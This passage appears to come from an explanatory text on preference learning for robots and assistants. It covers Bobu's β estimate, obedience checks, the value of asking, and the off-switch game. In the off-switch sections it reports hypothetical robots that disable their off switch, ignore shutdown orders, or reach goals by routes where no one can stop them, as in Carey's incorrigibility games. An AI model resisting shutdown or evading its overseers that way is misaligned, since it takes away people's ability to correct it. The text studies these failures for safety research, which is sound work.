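A robot that is correcting its motion while someone pushes it can't consider every combination of reward function and β in time. Bobu and colleagues therefore used a shortcut. The robot works out how its path changed in the respects it knows about, then finds the smallest push that would have had the same effect:

estimated β = *k* ÷ (2λ × (size of the push² − size of the smallest such push²))

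Here *k* is the number of directions in which a person can push and λ is how much effort matters to them. Someone who wants the cup lower will push roughly straight down, so the two sizes are close and β is high. Someone turning the cup upright may also lower it a little, but with more effort than lowering it requires, so β is low.

The robot then converts the estimate into a probability that the push concerned something it knows about. To do this, it needs examples of pushes that did and pushes that didn't, which the researchers collected from 12 more people. The lower the probability, the less the robot changes its beliefs.

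In the main study, another 12 people corrected a robot that carried the cup too high or at the wrong angle. In half of the tasks, the robot's hypotheses included what needed correcting. The researchers compared the new method with one that kept β fixed and learned from every push. The new method's final motion was significantly closer to the one people were trying to teach when the hypotheses were incomplete, but the researchers found no significant difference when they were complete.

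With a fixed β, pushes meant to turn the cup upright changed the weight the robot gave to the table, and its path began to oscillate. Participants noticed less of this unintended learning with the new method, but they didn't rate the robot significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. That makes sense, because a robot with no concept of an upright cup still can't learn to keep the cup that way.

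A low β also has several possible causes. The woman with the mugs would have produced the same numbers if she had put them away at random. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish missing hypotheses from a wrong model of how people choose. They suggest that a robot with a low β could ask for clarification, or dismiss the correction and carry on. Dismissing it would be a mistake if the person had pushed the arm away from a candle the robot didn't know about.

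### A trial period of obedience

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proposed another check, this one for robots that receive orders. Suppose a coffee robot scores drinks by size alone, with bigger always better or always worse. If a customer orders a medium, the robot will serve a small or a large, however often she repeats the order, because a medium can never score highest.

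A robot can test its model against the orders it receives. It takes each order separately and finds the reward function that makes that order most probable. If the model is adequate, the order should nearly always be the best action under that reward function. If it often isn't, the model is probably missing something. So the robot obeys every order during a trial period and counts how often the order is the best action under the reward function fitted to it. If this happens too rarely, the robot keeps obeying after the trial. Otherwise it starts to use its own judgement.

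In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, robots that lacked some of the relevant features did better with the check than without it. The check didn't hurt robots with a complete model in the long run. Including features that didn't matter to the person did little harm, and a robot that had them still did better than one that always obeyed, while a robot with missing features could do worse.

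Milli and colleagues advise designers to include too many features rather than too few. But extra features make it harder for a robot to detect that its model doesn't fit the teacher's behavior. Bobu and colleagues point out that a robot with a rich set of hypotheses can nearly always find one that explains a single demonstration, so it needs many varied demonstrations to discover that no hypothesis explains them all.

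The check can also miss a mistake in how the robot describes the world. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a robot that treats two different actions as the same one. Suppose the coffee robot doesn't distinguish decaf from regular coffee, and its owner always orders decaf. The robot records each order as "coffee", predicts the next one perfectly and passes the check, but then starts making regular coffee.

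### What a question is worth

A learner may need to ask what the person meant, because detecting a bad fit doesn't reveal it. Suppose a user tells her assistant to cancel her Friday meeting, and she has two that day. The assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that she means the first. Cancelling the right meeting has a value of 10, cancelling the wrong one has a value of −20, and interrupting her with a question reduces the total by 2.

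acting at once = 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

asking first = 10 − 2 = 8

If her answer is wrong or the assistant misunderstands it 10% of the time, asking is still better:

asking first = 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 − 2 = 5

With reliable answers, the assistant should ask which meeting she means unless it is already more than 93% sure. With the less reliable answers, this threshold falls to 83%, because asking is less useful when the answer may not settle the matter.

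Whether the assistant should ask depends on the stakes as well as the uncertainty. If cancelling the wrong meeting were still worth 6, perhaps because she was hoping to get out of both, acting at once would be worth 8.8 and the assistant shouldn't bother her with a question. This calculation accounts for the stakes, unlike the threshold that Ghose and colleagues' kitchen robot uses.

But the calculation uses the learner's own probabilities, which come from the model that may be wrong. An assistant that overestimates the 70% as 95% will value acting at once at 8.5 and won't ask. Its action is still worth only 1 on average, so the user ends up 7 worse off than if it had asked. The calculation may therefore fail to prompt a question from the assistants that most need to ask.

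An open question takes more effort to answer, but it lets the person name an option that was missing from the learner's choice set. If the user was thinking of a call that the assistant hadn't counted as a meeting, "Which one?" could reveal the mistake, while "The first or the second?" may get a misleading answer.

### A reason to leave the off switch alone

A learner can also tell its owner what it plans to do and give her a chance to stop it. If she shuts it down, that is evidence about what she wants, but the learner gets this evidence only if it leaves the off switch working. A robot with a fixed goal, such as fetching coffee, has a reason to disable the switch, because it can't fetch coffee while switched off.

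*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studied this choice in a small assistance game. The robot has a plan but doesn't know how valuable the plan is to the human. It can carry out the plan without letting her intervene, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Being off is worth 0.

Suppose the robot believes its plan has a 90% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 10% chance of being worth −40.

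carrying out the plan = 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5

waiting = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Waiting is better because she will stop the plan only if it is bad for her. The robot wants what is good for her, so it gains 4 by leaving the switch alone and has no reason to switch itself off, which would be worth 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if she always chooses correctly, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be good or bad for her. The same reasoning explains why free, accurate information can't make a decision-maker worse off on average.

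A robot that is unsure whether its plan is good gains from leaving its off switch alone only if the human's decision to press the switch depends on whether the plan is good. If a loose wire might cut the power at random, the robot would gain nothing by leaving the wire alone, because a power cut would contain no information about what anyone wants.

### When the person might press it by mistake

People sometimes stop good plans and allow bad ones. If the owner in the example does the wrong thing with probability *e*, waiting is worth

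0.9 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.1 × 40 × *e* = 9 − 13*e*

This is more than 5 as long as she errs less than 31% of the time. Now suppose the robot gives the bad outcome a probability of only 1%. Acting without her is worth 9.5 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.3*e*, so the robot will leave the switch alone only if she errs less than 4% of the time. If it gave the bad outcome a probability of zero, any chance of a mistake would be a reason to bypass her.

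Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for a robot whose belief about the plan's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

gain from waiting = σ² × her responsiveness − |μ| × P(she overrules the robot's best guess)

The human's responsiveness is how quickly, on average, she becomes more likely to allow a plan as its value rises. The robot has more reason to wait for her decision when it is unsure and she is a good judge, and less when it has a strong opinion and expects her to overrule it.

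A robot sometimes shouldn't defer to a person. The researchers give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't give the child an off switch. But a car with a wrong model of an adult passenger could use the same reasoning to deny her an off switch.

A designer could make the robot defer more often by making it more uncertain than the evidence justifies, but the robot would then be less useful because it would make too little use of what it knows. In the researchers' simulations, the loss of usefulness grew when the robot had more actions to choose from.

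The game also leaves out other ways to learn what people want. The researchers warn that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself whether to go ahead.

Later versions relax some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's best choice for any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that it depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models a person who has limited reasoning ability and may lose utility by sending a message. It again finds that the AI will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants, though uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking to tasks with many steps.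 In that game, the rewards the AI learns from give it a reason to accept oversight, even without built-in uncertainty about the human's goal.

### Certain and wrong

The uncertainty that makes a robot defer shrinks as the robot learns. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots obeyed less over time, until they followed an order only when it was the best thing to do. This is an improvement if the robot's model is correct. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot will always obey a person who never makes mistakes, but will sometimes disobey one who does, and will get better results for her by doing so. A robot with an incorrect model may disobey good orders just as confidently.

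Carey built a series of games to show how bad this can get. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 to its owner and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The owner knows which it is and tells the robot what to do. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has put a plus sign where a minus sign should be, in which case the robot believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

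Since both numbers are higher than 1, the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever its owner orders. In half of these cases, or 5% of all games, she loses 50 as a result. That is an average loss of 2.5 per game, and she can't make up for it because she gains at most 2 in any game.

Giving her an off switch doesn't help. The robot expects 0 from shutting down and at least 2 from carrying on, so it ignores the instruction. It is uncertain about what she wants, as the off-switch game requires, but it considers only two values, both wrong, and no order she could give would make it consider −50.

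Carey then tries several repairs:

- The designers can force the robot to shut down when told to. The owner then orders the safe action and shuts the robot down if it does something else, which earns her 0.9 on average. But if the robot can get the same result by a route on which nobody can press the switch, the faulty robot will take it.
- They can pay the robot a large reward for shutting down. Robots with the correct reward function will then want to shut down too, and won't do any work.
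- They can pay it exactly what it expected to earn by carrying on. In Carey's simple version of this, the robot leaves the switch alone if avoiding it has a small cost. If there is a small benefit instead, such as being able to use the switch's parts for something else, it avoids the switch.

These games and their error rates are invented, so we can't use them to estimate how often real systems would fail. But they show that the proof in the off-switch game depends on the robot having a correct set of possible reward functions and correct beliefs about them. People want an off switch mainly in case such assumptions are wrong. Carey would prefer a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can verify by itself and that the rest of the system has no reason to remove, but he doesn't specify how to design it.

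Even if a robot's switch works and the robot accepts correction, it may still misunderstand the person and continue to favour the wrong goal. For example, the block-building robot in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* made an L whichever of the two moves the person chose.

### Showing people what the learner believes

If the robot told the woman with the mugs "I think you prefer the shelf", she could quickly correct it by explaining about the colours. Such a message could also help in the case that Bobu and colleagues' method missed, where the robot confidently took concern about a person's clothes to be concern about the laptop. Its β was high, so it had no reason to ask, but the person would have recognised the mistake if the robot had stated its conclusion.

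Such messages would also make some of the earlier models more realistic. In the pragmatic-pedagogic kitchen, the cook has to work out what the robot currently believes before she can choose a useful action, and a display could show her. Bobu and colleagues say that giving people this kind of feedback needs more work.

But a robot's beliefs may be hard to put into words. The arm in that study had three weights that a person could understand, while a neural network can have billions of parameters, so a short summary may leave out the belief that is wrong. Even an accurate summary helps only if the person reads it, and someone approving 50 summaries a day will probably stop checking them.

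### Teaching people to fit the model

Designers can try to get people to give signals that fit the model, instead of fitting the model to the people. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested this by asking people to compare short clips of a delivery van. The researchers tried to push people towards judging each clip either by the points it earned or by the quality of the driver's decisions.

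| What the researchers did | People in each group | Moved people towards judging outcomes? | Moved people towards judging decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the relevant number beside each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people to work out the number | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people on the van, then tested them on a spaceship | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

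The displayed numbers worked although nobody told people to use them, whereas training involved explanations, a worked example and practice with feedback. The researchers think people who learned to judge decisions didn't carry this over to the spaceship because they were tired. Working out how far a driver fell short of the best possible driving is harder than adding up points, and these people reported more trouble concentrating. But the untrained group already judged decisions more than outcomes, so this training had less room to make a difference.

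The researchers reworded the question "Which path do you prefer?" as "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Rewording is by far the easiest method, but its effects are hard to predict. In a version of the game with an element of chance, they asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that people would consider how much each clip improved the van's prospects. The only significant effect was to move people towards judging decisions, which a different question was meant to do.

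Algorithms usually learned better from signals that fitted their model better, and more often produced near-perfect driving. The exception was training people to judge outcomes in the van game. Their choices then fitted the algorithm's model better, but the algorithm did worse. The researchers think this happened because different reward functions can explain the same judgements of outcomes. As in Milli and Dragan's tea and coffee example, better predictions didn't lead to better inferences.

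The researchers say they change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences. Their experiments couldn't really test this, because everyone learned the van's reward function beforehand. People judging what they themselves want from an assistant might change their minds during the training.

One objection is that machines should adapt to people, so people shouldn't have to learn how a machine models them. This objection is weaker for paid evaluators, who already follow written guidelines, than for someone who has just bought a household robot.

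The training can also have unwanted effects outside the task. In the fairness experiments described earlier, people who had changed their behaviour to train an AI kept behaving that way after the training ended.

People adapt to machines without instruction, as the job applicants who emphasized their analytical side did. A clear question at least shows them which kind of adaptation is useful. Designers also need to make sure the learner expects the behaviour they have taught people, as with the short-sighted demonstrations that Chan and colleagues suggested.

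Training users can also hide the evidence that a model is incomplete. Suppose the robot's designers told the woman to choose one place for all her mugs, because their model doesn't represent colour. She would put all ten on the shelf. The robot would then infer a high β, have no reason to ask a question, and never find out that she wanted the white mugs in the cupboard.
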